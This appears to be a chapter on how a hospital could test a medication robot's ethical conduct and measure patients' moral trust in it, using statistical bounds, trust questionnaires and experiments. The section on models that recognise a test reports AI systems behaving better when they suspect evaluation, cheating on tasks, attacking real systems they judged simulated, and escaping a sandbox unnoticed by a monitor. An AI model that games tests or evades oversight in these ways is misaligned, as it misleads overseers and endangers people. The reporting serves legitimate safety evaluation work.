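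Tests also depend on people recognising violations. If the people marking the trials notice only four violations in five, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. A larger problem is that they may disagree about what counts as a violation. Testing works best for principles with a clear breach, such as "never tell the daughter". For "respect the patient's autonomy", a robot may have a clean record only because the markers were lenient.

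### One success and consistent success

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much a single good answer can hide. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The authors at Google tested 18 language models and scored them in several ways:

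- On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly.
- When one success in a family was enough, all five scored 100%.
- When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%.

Kelly and colleagues call the second measure a model's ceiling and the third its floor. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between the two was about 80 percentage points.

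A hospital that lets the robot repeat a failed trial, or marks a scenario as passed after one good run, is measuring the robot's best performance, but patients also have to live with its worst. If a robot gets each decision right 97% of the time, with independent errors, and makes four decisions a day about a patient, it has only about a 43% chance of going a week without making a mistake about that patient (0.97²⁸).

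Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. The questions weren't about ethics, but a robot has to see whether a cup of pills is empty, and if it misjudges that, it will apply a sound principle to the wrong facts.

### Strange errors

Suppose a hospital finds that a nurse and a robot each handle 99% of refusals correctly. Some philosophers argue that patients still shouldn't necessarily have equal confidence in both, because machines make *strange errors*. These are errors that people would find wildly wrong and that result from something in the input they wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant. In a 2014 example, a neural network labeled a photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99% confidence after the image was altered too slightly for a person to notice. Unaltered photographs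 can produce such errors too.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who is nearly always right about which pictures show cubes. Occasionally, though, he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most people who heard him would start to doubt everything he had told them about cubes, even though his score was still excellent.

A score shows how many errors were made, but not what kind. With human experts this rarely matters, because other people make the same sorts of error and know roughly when to expect them. A nurse who misjudges 1% of refusals will mostly misjudge the borderline ones, and her colleagues can check those. The robot's 1% could include plain refusals. For example, the pattern on a patient's blanket could cause the robot to record that he swallowed a pill he had plainly refused, and nobody would know to check patients with patterned blankets.

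The argument seems right about how to supervise a machine, but weaker when applied to a single answer. Suppose a medical AI is right in 990 cases out of 1,000 and an oncologist in 950. If they disagree about a patient who resembles the test cases, the AI is more likely to be right, however odd its mistakes are. But odd mistakes can be more harmful and harder to catch. If the oncologist's 50 errors each delay treatment by a week, while two of the AI's ten errors kill someone, a hospital could reasonably prefer the oncologist.

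A robot also needs a wide range of possible actions to make strange errors. One that can only notify the doctor or stay silent can make a serious mistake, but hardly a bizarre one. A robot run by a language model can say almost anything and carry things around, so it can go wrong in many more ways.

One could require a machine's answers to stay within a fixed distance of the truth, as measured by how similar people judge them to be. Calling a cube a "hippopotamus" would then break the rule. But no finite number of tests can confirm that the machine follows the rule for every possible input, and the rule might exclude a machine that is more accurate overall. Physical limits, such as letting the robot carry only one dose, provide part of the same benefit.

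Ethical tests should also include questions whose answers are obvious to people. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* discusses a problem called Cake or Death, in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. Philosophers' dilemmas never include this choice because everyone already knows the answer. Machines have no common sense unless somebody supplies it, and a test with only hard cases would not show that it was missing.

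### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the robot behaves the same in a test as it does at work. Language models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

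If a robot suspected a test that often, and behaved better whenever it did, only 4% of 300,000 clean trials, or 12,000, would count as evidence about its ordinary conduct. The upper bound on its violation rate would then be 1 in 4,000, or 50 violations a day in the fleet. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, therefore distinguishes a model's awareness of tests from its *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is in one. A model with perfect invariance could recognise every test and do no harm to the results. Anthropic looks for signs of awareness inside the model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it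 from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, this doesn't reveal whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

Other evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

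*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, and telling them a false purpose changed the results in the opposite direction. A model that guesses wrongly what its testers want may therefore look less safe than it is.

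So to correct for the robot's awareness of being tested, a hospital has to compare how the robot behaves in tests with how it behaves at work. It can't correct for this by taking a fixed amount off the robot's score.

Developers face the same difficulty when they argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of tests more often than the company believes. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's argument that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"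 and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's report, so they couldn't check much of the evidence behind it.

They were writing about catastrophes, which are much more serious than a missed pill. But a robot can also be safe only because it lacks the skill to do harm, as Chang and colleagues' action models were.

### How far this applies to robots

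Awareness of tests is not a problem for the Andersons' robot, and it would be a problem for Dargasz's ranked list of reasons only if a judge added a reason about tests.

A robot run by a language model might notice that it is being tested, because the same model that notices tests on a computer would be interpreting the robot's camera images. The studies of Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's agents concern software, so they are only indirect evidence about robots. A model could probably recognize a test more easily in a simulated kitchen than in a real ward. But a laboratory also has clues, such as a mannequin in the bed or an actor who repeatedly refuses pills.

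A robot could also make the opposite mistake and take real people for part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test that didn't involve them. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Chang and colleagues' models made a similar mistake when they called a baby a doll. A care robot that mistook a patient for an actor might see no harm in letting him miss a dose.

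For this reason, a violation during a test should count even if the robot had concluded that the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend the same for software agents. A test that finds no violations should be interpreted more cautiously. When AISI tested two earlier Anthropic models, neither tried to sabotage safety research unprompted, but AISI declined to conclude that they never would, because they might have recognised the test and AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

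The hospital can make its tests harder to recognise by running them on the ward, without warning, among ordinary patients. It can also present pairs of scenes that differ only in some sign of a test, such as a clipboard, and see whether the robot's decision changes.

### Combining the evidence

The best statistical evidence comes from checking the robot's real work. A fleet that makes 200,000 relevant decisions a day passes 300,000 on its second day, but only decisions that someone examines count as evidence. Suppose the hospital picks 1% of each day's decisions at random for review. Auditors would review 2,000 decisions a day and reach 300,000 in 150 days. At two minutes per decision, this would take about eight full-time auditors. The robot couldn't behave better for the sample, because the decisions would be picked after it had made them, and the sample would have the same mix of cases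 as the wards.

However, patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. It would be sensible to start with a few robots and low-risk medicines, and to leave every other decision to a nurse until the record is long enough.

Monitoring can also stop some violations as they happen. A monitor, which may be another AI model, checks what the robot does and sometimes its written reasoning. The 凤凰网科技 news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026) describes an AISI experiment that tested whether models could break out of a restricted computer environment while a monitor checked only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was the weakest of the simulated environments, and AISI tested the model with its safeguards off. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where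 misconduct is hard to hide. Misconduct by a robot on a hospital ward can be harder to hide because a nurse can count the pills.

Arnold and Scheutz worried that a robot could make a good decision for a bad reason, which reading its reasoning could reveal. An inspector can look up the numbers in the Andersons' robot, but what a language model writes down is becoming a less complete record of its reasoning. According to the same news report, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than they expected. Tools that read a model's internal states may help, but they are better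 at raising suspicions than at showing that nothing is wrong.

How strong a claim the hospital can make depends on how the robot works. For a robot like the Andersons', model checking can show that the program always applies the published principle to the information it has. Trials and audits can estimate how often that information is wrong. If auditors found no violation in 300,000 randomly chosen decisions, the hospital could state with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 100,000 breaks the principle, for this version of the program and similar patients.

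For a robot run by a language model, "always" is justified only for limits outside the model, such as a locked cupboard or a separate, verified program that blocks any message to a patient's family. For everything else, the hospital has to rely on the number, which needs more evidence behind it than the simpler robot's does. The hospital should publish the number separately for rare kinds of patient and report whether staged tests and audits of ordinary work gave the same result. If they differ, it should rely on the audits. It should also start counting again whenever the manufacturer changes the model.

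## How psychologists measure moral trust in a robot

A hospital can't tell from its robot's published violation rate whether patients trust the robot, because some will never see the figure and others may still distrust the robot after seeing it. Psychologists measure this trust by asking people or by watching what they do. Most of this research draws on a model of trust that management researchers devised for people at work.

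### From managers to machines

In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed a model of what makes people willing to be vulnerable to one another. Suppose an employee is deciding whether to admit a mistake to his manager. According to their model, his willingness depends partly on his general *propensity to trust*, which matters most when he knows little about her. It also depends on how far he thinks she has three qualities:

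- *ability*, meaning that she is competent;
- *benevolence*, meaning that she has his interests at heart;
- *integrity*, meaning that she has values he shares and sticks to them.

In the model, risk also affects whether a person acts on their trust. An employee who thinks well of his manager may still keep quiet if he could lose his job by speaking up.

John Lee and Katrina See adapted the model to automation in 2004. Ability became *performance*, integrity became *process* (how the machine works), and benevolence became *purpose* (what its designers meant it for). These terms avoid the question of whether a machine cares about anyone, but they lose some of the moral content. A later scale of this type includes an item on whether the system is "programmed specifically to complete this task". Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial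 intelligence* that a system could meet that standard and still serve an unethical purpose.

Other researchers kept the original questions and changed "person" to "robot". In *Trusting Robocop* (2019), Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a guard robot that fires a strobe light at a confused visitor. The viewers then rated statements such as "The robot is very concerned about others' welfare." Their answers to the five benevolence items had a *Cronbach's alpha* of 0.90, where a value close to 1 means that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest. This consistency doesn't show that the viewers believed the robot was concerned about anyone.

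The model in Prahl's *Mortal vs. Machine* leaves out benevolence, keeps ability, and adds *value congruence*, meaning that the robot sets the same priorities as the person when making trade-offs. The model suits the medication robot well, since a patient could compare the robot's ranking of health and autonomy with his own. But it would miss a patient's belief that the robot means him well, which may affect what he tells the robot even if the belief is false.

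### From 62 words to 16

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built the best-known questionnaire that separates moral trust from performance trust, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or MDMT. They wanted it to work for people, robots and even animals. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, and Korpan (2024), in *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust*, describe how they chose its items:

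1. They collected 62 words and phrases about trustworthiness, such as "skilled" and "honest", from research papers and a thesaurus. Participants rated whether each was closer to trusting that an agent can do a task or to trusting that it won't put you at risk.
2. Malle and Ullman had expected two groups of words, but the ratings fell into four, which they called reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. They kept 20 words.
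3. In a second study, people sorted an expanded list of 32 words into bins with those four names, or into a fifth bin marked "other". For the best words in each bin, between 51% and 88% of people agreed on where they belonged.
4. Malle and Ullman took the top three words for each group and added one that plainly fitted, which made 16.

Respondents rate how well each word describes the robot, from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"). They can choose "Does Not Fit" instead if a word doesn't seem to apply, such as "sincere" for a lift.

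None of the four groups covered benevolence, which Mayer and his colleagues had considered essential. Ullman therefore ran another sorting study for his dissertation, *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021). Its 41 words included "kind" and "looks out for others". This time the 92 participants could make between two and six groups and name them afterwards. Although fewer groups would have been less work, 74% of them made at least four. The names they used most often were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring".

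The second version of the MDMT has five subscales of four terms each. The reliable and competent subscales measure performance trust, while the ethical, transparent and benevolent subscales measure moral trust. The benevolent subscale is new, and its terms are "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill" (*Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, 2024).

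### Scoring one patient

Imagine a patient whose robot has brought his pills on time for a month. Last week he refused one, and the robot emailed his doctor without telling him. The table shows how he might fill in the first version of the questionnaire. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) gives that version's items and scoring rules.

| Subscale | His ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable 7, predictable 6, someone you can count on 6, consistent 7 | 6.5 |
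| Capable | capable 6, skilled 5, competent 6, meticulous 7 | 6.0 |
| Ethical | ethical 2, respectable 3, principled 4, has integrity 1 | 2.5 |
| Sincere | candid 1; "Does Not Fit" for sincere, genuine and authentic | 1.0 |

His performance trust score is the average of the first eight ratings, 50/8, or about 6.3. His moral trust score is the average of the five moral ratings he gave, 11/5, or 2.2, because "Does Not Fit" counts as a missing answer. His sincere score is based on only one of those five ratings.

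Without the "Does Not Fit" option, he would have had to rate the three words he left out. Rating all three 0 would have lowered his moral trust score to about 1.4, and rating them all 4 would have raised it to about 2.9. Either way, he could not have recorded his view that it makes no sense to call a robot genuine.

The hospital can learn from these scores that bringing the pills more punctually won't gain his trust, but not that he objects to the email. Malle and Ullman themselves think a single question may be enough when researchers can specify what they want to know. The hospital would learn more by asking him, "Do you trust the robot to tell you before it contacts your doctor?"

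### Two kinds of trust or five

People who know the difference between "ethical" and "sincere" may still give a robot the same rating for both. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), Ullman and Malle tested whether the four subscales respond to different news about a robot. They recruited 798 adults online for a four-minute study and excluded 39 for poor answers. Each participant read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, rated it on all 16 words, then read that its behaviour had changed and rated it again.

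The change concerned one of the four dimensions and was either for the better or for the worse. With four settings, this made 32 conditions of about 25 people each. In the airport, the robot picked out suspicious travellers for body searches, and the news was as follows:

| Dimension | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Completes its task 10 times out of 10, up from 7 | Completes it 4 times out of 10, down from 7 |
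| Capable | Works by itself | Works only when a supervisor prompts it |
| Ethical | Complies with all the airport's procedures, not just most | Disregards the procedures |
| Sincere | Communicates its reason for choosing someone | Doesn't communicate the real reason |

Good news raised scores and bad news lowered them. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for 43% of the variation in how much the reliable score changed, 39% for the capable score, and 17% each for the ethical and sincere scores. The subscales also responded to news about qualities other than the ones they measured. Reliable and capable scores moved together, and so did ethical and sincere scores.

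Ullman and Malle then used principal components analysis, a method for finding a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in many answers. They found two patterns. One contained all eight performance words and accounted for 35.2% of the variation, and the other contained all eight moral words and accounted for 29.4%.

This is good evidence that people distinguish performance trust from moral trust, but weaker evidence that they make no finer distinctions, because the news about capability and sincerity hardly changed any scores. A robot that waits for a supervisor's prompt before searching someone may seem well behaved rather than incapable. In a later experiment in Ullman's dissertation, all five subscales of the second version responded differently, and benevolence scores changed most when people learned something about the agent's kindness. But Malle and Ullman report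 that correlations between subscales are often above 0.5 and that most analyses still find only two factors.

High correlations make it hard to say that a robot is strong on one subscale and weak on another. If two subscales have equal spread, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Reliability here means the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. The ethical and sincere subscales had alphas of about 0.8 in the 2019 study, which can serve as estimates of their reliability. If their scores correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the difference between them is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so half of the variation in that difference is error. For two broad scores with reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of the difference is 0.8. A hospital could therefore say with some confidence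 that a patient trusts the robot's performance more than its morals. It would need much more evidence to say that he finds the robot ethical but insincere.

An experiment with a physical robot gives some support to the broad distinction between moral trust and performance trust. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), an operator made a small humanoid robot violate participants' trust. Their moral trust then fell significantly (p = 0.003), while the change in their performance trust was not significant (p = 0.07). But technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, and 0.07 is close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so performance trust may well have changed too.

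### Belief, attitude and behaviour

Everett and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers measure as trust. *Perceived trustworthiness* is a belief about the robot's qualities, *attitudinal trust* is a willingness to rely on it when the outcome is uncertain, and *trusting behaviour* is actually relying on it. In the usual model, the belief leads to the attitude and the attitude leads to the behaviour, but either step can fail. For example, a daughter may think well of the robot and still handle her father's medicine herself.

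The MDMT measures perceived trustworthiness, as its makers acknowledge. Gallimore and colleagues separately measured willingness to rely on the robot, using ten items such as "I would rely on the robot without hesitation." Many questionnaires mix the two. For example, Jian, Bisantz and Drury's widely used 12-item scale from 2000 combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" with "I am confident in the system" in a single score.

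That scale also includes statements such as "The system is deceptive", as if distrust were the opposite of trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski and Brühlmann, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. The participants' answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than one. This agrees with Hawley's point that someone can decline to trust without distrusting. A new patient with no opinion of the robot and a patient who thinks it spies on him would both score low on trust, but only the second would score high on distrust.

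A single score can also give morality the wrong weight. Of the twelve scales that Everett and colleagues compare, only six have items about both performance and morality. They cite a study of 20 AI systems in which beliefs about performance were the stronger indicator of overall trust in Google Maps, while beliefs about morality were stronger for autonomous killer drones. A robot that delivers pills and keeps secrets probably needs a separate score for each.

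Everett and colleagues argue that people may treat AI as something they can trust, even if some philosophers are right that a robot can't meet the requirements for trust. Psychologists would then still have something to measure. Everett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Landes, Claessens and Everett in which participants found it natural and sensible to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number.

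The moon is a useful comparison because its movements are extremely predictable. If people used "trust" for anything predictable, they should have been willing to trust the moon. But few people have anything at stake when they rely on the moon, so "I trust my brakes" would have been a harder test. Nickel and Nguyen would expect people to accept that sentence too. The finding shows that respondents understand the question, but not that they are right to regard AI as having good intentions.

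### Watching what people do

Behavioural measures avoid some problems with words. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, researchers infer trust when people follow a system's advice, hand decisions over to it or check it less often. They also measure physical signs such as a drop in skin conductance, which suggests that a person is calmer, but a patient might be calm because he is drowsy rather than because he trusts the robot.

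People may take the same action for different reasons. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, two people may both rely on a machine even if only one considers it trustworthy. On a ward, a patient may take his pills from the robot because nobody else brings them. What people report and what they do also differ often enough that one research team coined the term "trust reliance paradox", according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. In a study across several cultures that Everett and colleagues cite, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but both changed their judgements by similar amounts.

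Moral trust is especially hard to observe. Some researchers have people play the trust game with an AI, sending it money that it can return or keep. Everett and colleagues note that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so it is unclear what the person is trusting the AI to resist. Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, surveyed experiments from 2018 and 2019 and distinguished performance-based trust from relationship-based trust. They also checked whether each paper's definition of trust, research question and measure concerned the same kind, since researchers could define trust as a relationship but measure only whether people follow a robot's directions.

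A better measure would use an action that is risky only if the robot acts unethically. A nurse who stops counting the pills after each round is mostly showing trust in the robot's performance. But suppose the robot promises a patient not to tell his daughter about a skipped dose, and he then tells it about one. That is evidence of moral trust, provided he would mind her finding out. The hospital could ask him beforehand whether he would mind, and offer him a nurse to talk to instead so that he has a real choice.

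### Seeing a robot as a moral agent

The Perceived Moral Agency Scale, which Jaime Banks published in 2019, measures how much people see a machine as a moral agent, whether or not it is one. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)* (2024), the scale's ten items cover two dimensions. *Morality* concerns the machine's moral thinking and intuitions. *Dependency* concerns how much it relies on its programming or on human control, and more dependency counts as less agency.

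How much moral agency people see in a robot may not match how much moral trust they have in it. A patient may trust the medication robot to respect his refusals because he thinks it can only do what its program tells it. He would score high on both dependency and moral trust. Another patient may fear the robot because he believes it makes up its own mind. People similarly distrust human villains, though they regard them as moral agents.

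Using both scales would help a hospital interpret its results. If patients gave the robot high moral ratings and low dependency ratings, they might be expecting judgement it doesn't have. If they rated it high on both, they might be crediting the people who programmed it.

### What a "sincere" rating means

Psychologists call a measure *reliable* if it gives consistent results and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The MDMT's subscales are fairly consistent, with alphas between about 0.7 and 0.9, but their validity is harder to establish, especially for the moral words.

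A person is sincere if she means what she says, but a patient who rates a robot 6 for "sincere" might mean that what it tells him matches its records, that its makers haven't designed it to mislead him, or that it has a warm voice. Only the first two are relevant to whether he should believe the robot when it says it has told nobody. If a new voice raised the robot's score for "sincere" by two points, the hospital couldn't tell from the score whether patients now thought the robot was more honest or had started reading the word differently.

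Some people think moral words don't apply to robots. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark and colleagues report that participants rated several questionnaire items as non-applicable, including "This robot is principled". Letting people answer "Does Not Fit" avoids meaningless ratings, but it can distort comparisons. Suppose 100 patients rate a locked pill dispenser. Sixty mark every moral word "Does Not Fit", and the other 40 give it an average of 5. If all 100 give a robot an average of 4.5, the dispenser scores higher on moral trust, although most patients thought the moral words didn't apply to it. Malle and Ullman report that simpler robots regularly get more "Does Not Fit" answers, so researchers should always publish the share of people who chose that answer.

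Korpan doubts that the MDMT's validation shows much about real encounters, because participants read sentences about robots and never met one. In the validation of the second version, 76.5% of participants described themselves as non-Hispanic white. Korpan recommends developing measures together with the people who will live with a robot. In interviews by other researchers, older adults raised concerns about robot assistants that included privacy, control and companionship. None of the MDMT's words refers directly to privacy, which may matter most to a patient with a secret.

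The HRI Scale Database reviews questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction and scores each against 13 guidelines. The Perceived Moral Agency Scale scores 85%. The first version of the MDMT scores 62% in the database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* entry. The reviewers found no reported validity test, no full list of the original items, and no report of how strongly each item was linked to its factor. They also found no explanation of how Malle and Ullman removed items or settled on the number of factors. The second version scores only 23% in the database's *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* entry, which also lists reliability, validity and the final items as unreported.

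These ratings reflect only what a publication reports, which may not be everything the researchers did. The reviewers judged the second version by a short summary that refers readers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the detail. Everett and colleagues credit the first version with validity tests, including sorting tasks and an experiment. The low scores are therefore a reason to read the dissertation before using the measure, not proof that it fails. Malle and Ullman accept that the measure needs more validation. They explain that researchers normally validate a new measure against an established standard, but research on robots has hardly any, so the measures and the standards have to improve together.

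Even a perfectly valid trust scale would measure only what people believe about a robot. If a doctor has entered the wrong harm setting, patients have no reason to lower their ratings until the mistake causes visible trouble. Surveying ten thousand patients instead of a hundred would give the hospital a more precise measure of their trust, but it wouldn't help the hospital find the wrong setting.

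## Whether people's trust matches how a robot behaves

Patients' trust in the medication robot is *calibrated* if it matches how trustworthy the robot is. A patient trusts the robot too little if he hides his pills from it when it would keep his secret, and too much if he confides in it when it reports everything to his daughter. Experiments can help show whether trust is calibrated, because researchers control the robot's behaviour and can see whether people's trust changes with it.

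### Selfish robots and incompetent robots

A robot might miss a patient's dose because it dropped the pill, or because it skipped him to save time. He goes without the pill either way, but he may find the first failure easier to forgive. Zahra Rezaei Khavas and colleagues designed an online game to compare such failures, which they introduced in *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021). A person and a robot search an area for hidden targets. After each of ten rounds, the person decides whether to accept the robot's score, and only then learns what it collected. Trivedi, Khavas and Robinette (2022), in *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment*, list three kinds of target:

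| Target | Team's score | Robot's own score | What collecting it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold star | +100 | 0 | The robot is doing its job |
| Red circle | −100 | 0 | The robot is incompetent |
| Pink triangle | −100 | +100 | The robot is selfish |

Each of the two bad targets lowers the team's score by 100, so a player who cares only about the team has equal reason to reject either robot's score. About 100 people played. Khavas and colleagues later reported that people trusted the selfish robot less overall, were less willing to contribute to the team's score, and hesitated longer before deciding.

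Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) used a similar game in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*. A person and a robot collect coins in a maze for seven rounds, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to share the coins with the team or keep them. The robot shares its coins for the first three rounds. In the last four, one version of the robot has no coins to share and the other keeps its coins, so the team gets no coins from either version.

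A first analysis of this experiment covered 217 people. It measured the size of each effect by *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for after excluding the variation due to other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The kind of violation had a large effect on moral trust (0.24) and no significant effect on performance trust (0.01). The table covers about 50 of these people, whose robots offered no excuse or apology. Ratings are out of 7.

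| Measure | Robot found nothing | Robot kept its coins |
|---|---|---|
| "Competent" subscale | 3.90 | 5.05 |
| "Ethical" subscale | 4.00 | 3.10 |
| Overall trust | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Honesty, after its first violation | 5.86 | 3.00 |
| Honesty, after its fourth violation | 5.14 | 2.54 |
| People who kept their own coins in the last round | 22% | 61% |

Overall trust was about the same for both robots, which contradicts the earlier result, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. People still told the robots apart clearly. They rated one lower on competence and the other lower on ethics, and far more of them stopped sharing with the selfish robot.

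The honesty ratings also fell much more after the first selfish act than after the next three. Before it, they were close to 7. If trust had followed the violation rate, it would have fallen more gradually. But people learn a lot about what a partner is willing to do from a single deliberate betrayal, so a steep early drop may be reasonable.

It also seems reasonable to react more strongly to a robot's selfishness than to its incompetence, even when both do the same harm. A selfish robot will fail people more often when it has more to gain, while a clumsy one will probably drop pills about as often regardless of the stakes.

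But moral breaches by a robot don't always upset people most. *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* compares how people felt after a human or a robot partner let them down. Their positive feelings fell more with a robot when the partner lacked ability, and more with a human when the partner lacked integrity or benevolence. Failures of ability also had a stronger effect on negative feelings than failures of integrity did. Perhaps people expect machines to work but not to be loyal. A patient with that attitude might be angrier about a late pill than about the robot telling his daughter something private, at least until he saw what she did with the information.

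### Aversion to machines that make moral decisions

Some distrust has little to do with what a particular robot does. In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This was partly because people thought that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce this aversion by limiting the machine to giving advice, and by describing it as more expert or more able to feel. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

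Everett and colleagues report that this aversion is stronger for moral decisions than for other decisions that machines make. Although autonomous weapons might be more efficient than human soldiers, people also strongly distrust them, largely because they see them as less moral.

This aversion may be reasonable even if it persists after a good outcome, because one good outcome is weak evidence about a decision-maker. Someone who doubts that a machine understands suffering may reasonably worry about how it will act in a case nobody planned for. But if people are still averse after thousands of audited decisions have turned out well, they are no longer responding to the evidence, and patients may turn down a robot that would treat them better than an overworked nurse would.

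People also care which principles a machine applies. Simon Myers and Jim Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people, comparing trust in human and artificial moral advisers. Participants trusted the artificial advisers less. They especially distrusted advisers, human or artificial, who gave *utilitarian* advice, which recommends whatever produces the most good overall, even at one person's expense. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even when participants agreed with an artificial adviser's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human adviser.

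A robot can follow its principles perfectly and still lose trust. Suppose a ward has one free nurse, and its robot sends her to three patients in moderate pain instead of the one who called first and is in slightly worse pain. If the robot's principle is to relieve the most pain, its violation rate is zero. The patient who called first may still trust it less, because he has learned that it will pass him over when it can relieve more pain by helping others. He is right about what the robot will do, and he objects to the principle rather than to how well the robot follows it.

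Self-interest can also lead people to trust a robot for the wrong reasons. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians, and that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. A hospital robot that always answered one patient's calls first would probably get excellent ratings from him, so the hospital would learn more about its fairness from the other patients' ratings.

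### A patient who refuses her medicine

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, studied a dilemma very close to that of the Andersons' robot. They asked 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, to read a short story set in 2035. Lena, who is either a nurse or a nursing robot, looks after a woman at home. The woman has no cognitive problems and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either respects the refusal or rejects it and tells the woman she will have to take the medicine.

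Each person read one of the eight versions and rated Lena from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, with the nurse and the robot combined.

| Judgement of Lena | Respects the refusal | Insists | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her behaviour is morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 | 0.082 |
| She is warm | 4.88 | 3.39 | 0.246 |
| She is competent | 4.83 | 5.14 | 0.016 |
| She is trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 | 0.013 |

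People thought it better for Lena, who was either a nurse or a robot, to respect a refusal to take medicine. They found her much warmer when she did, but trusted her slightly less. Trust was lower only when she had explained the benefits of the medicine (5.01 against 5.54), not when she had explained the harm of not taking it. Trust did not differ significantly between the nurse and the robot, though people held the robot less responsible for its decision (3.30 against 4.44).

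The words in the trustworthiness score, "reliable", "sincere" and "honest", may partly explain why people trusted Lena less when she did what they thought was right. The MDMT classes "reliable" as a performance trait. The story describes Lena as following medical instructions, so she may seem more reliable when she insists. She may also seem less sincere if she praises a medicine and then readily gives up on it. Separate scores for the three words would help to decide between these explanations.

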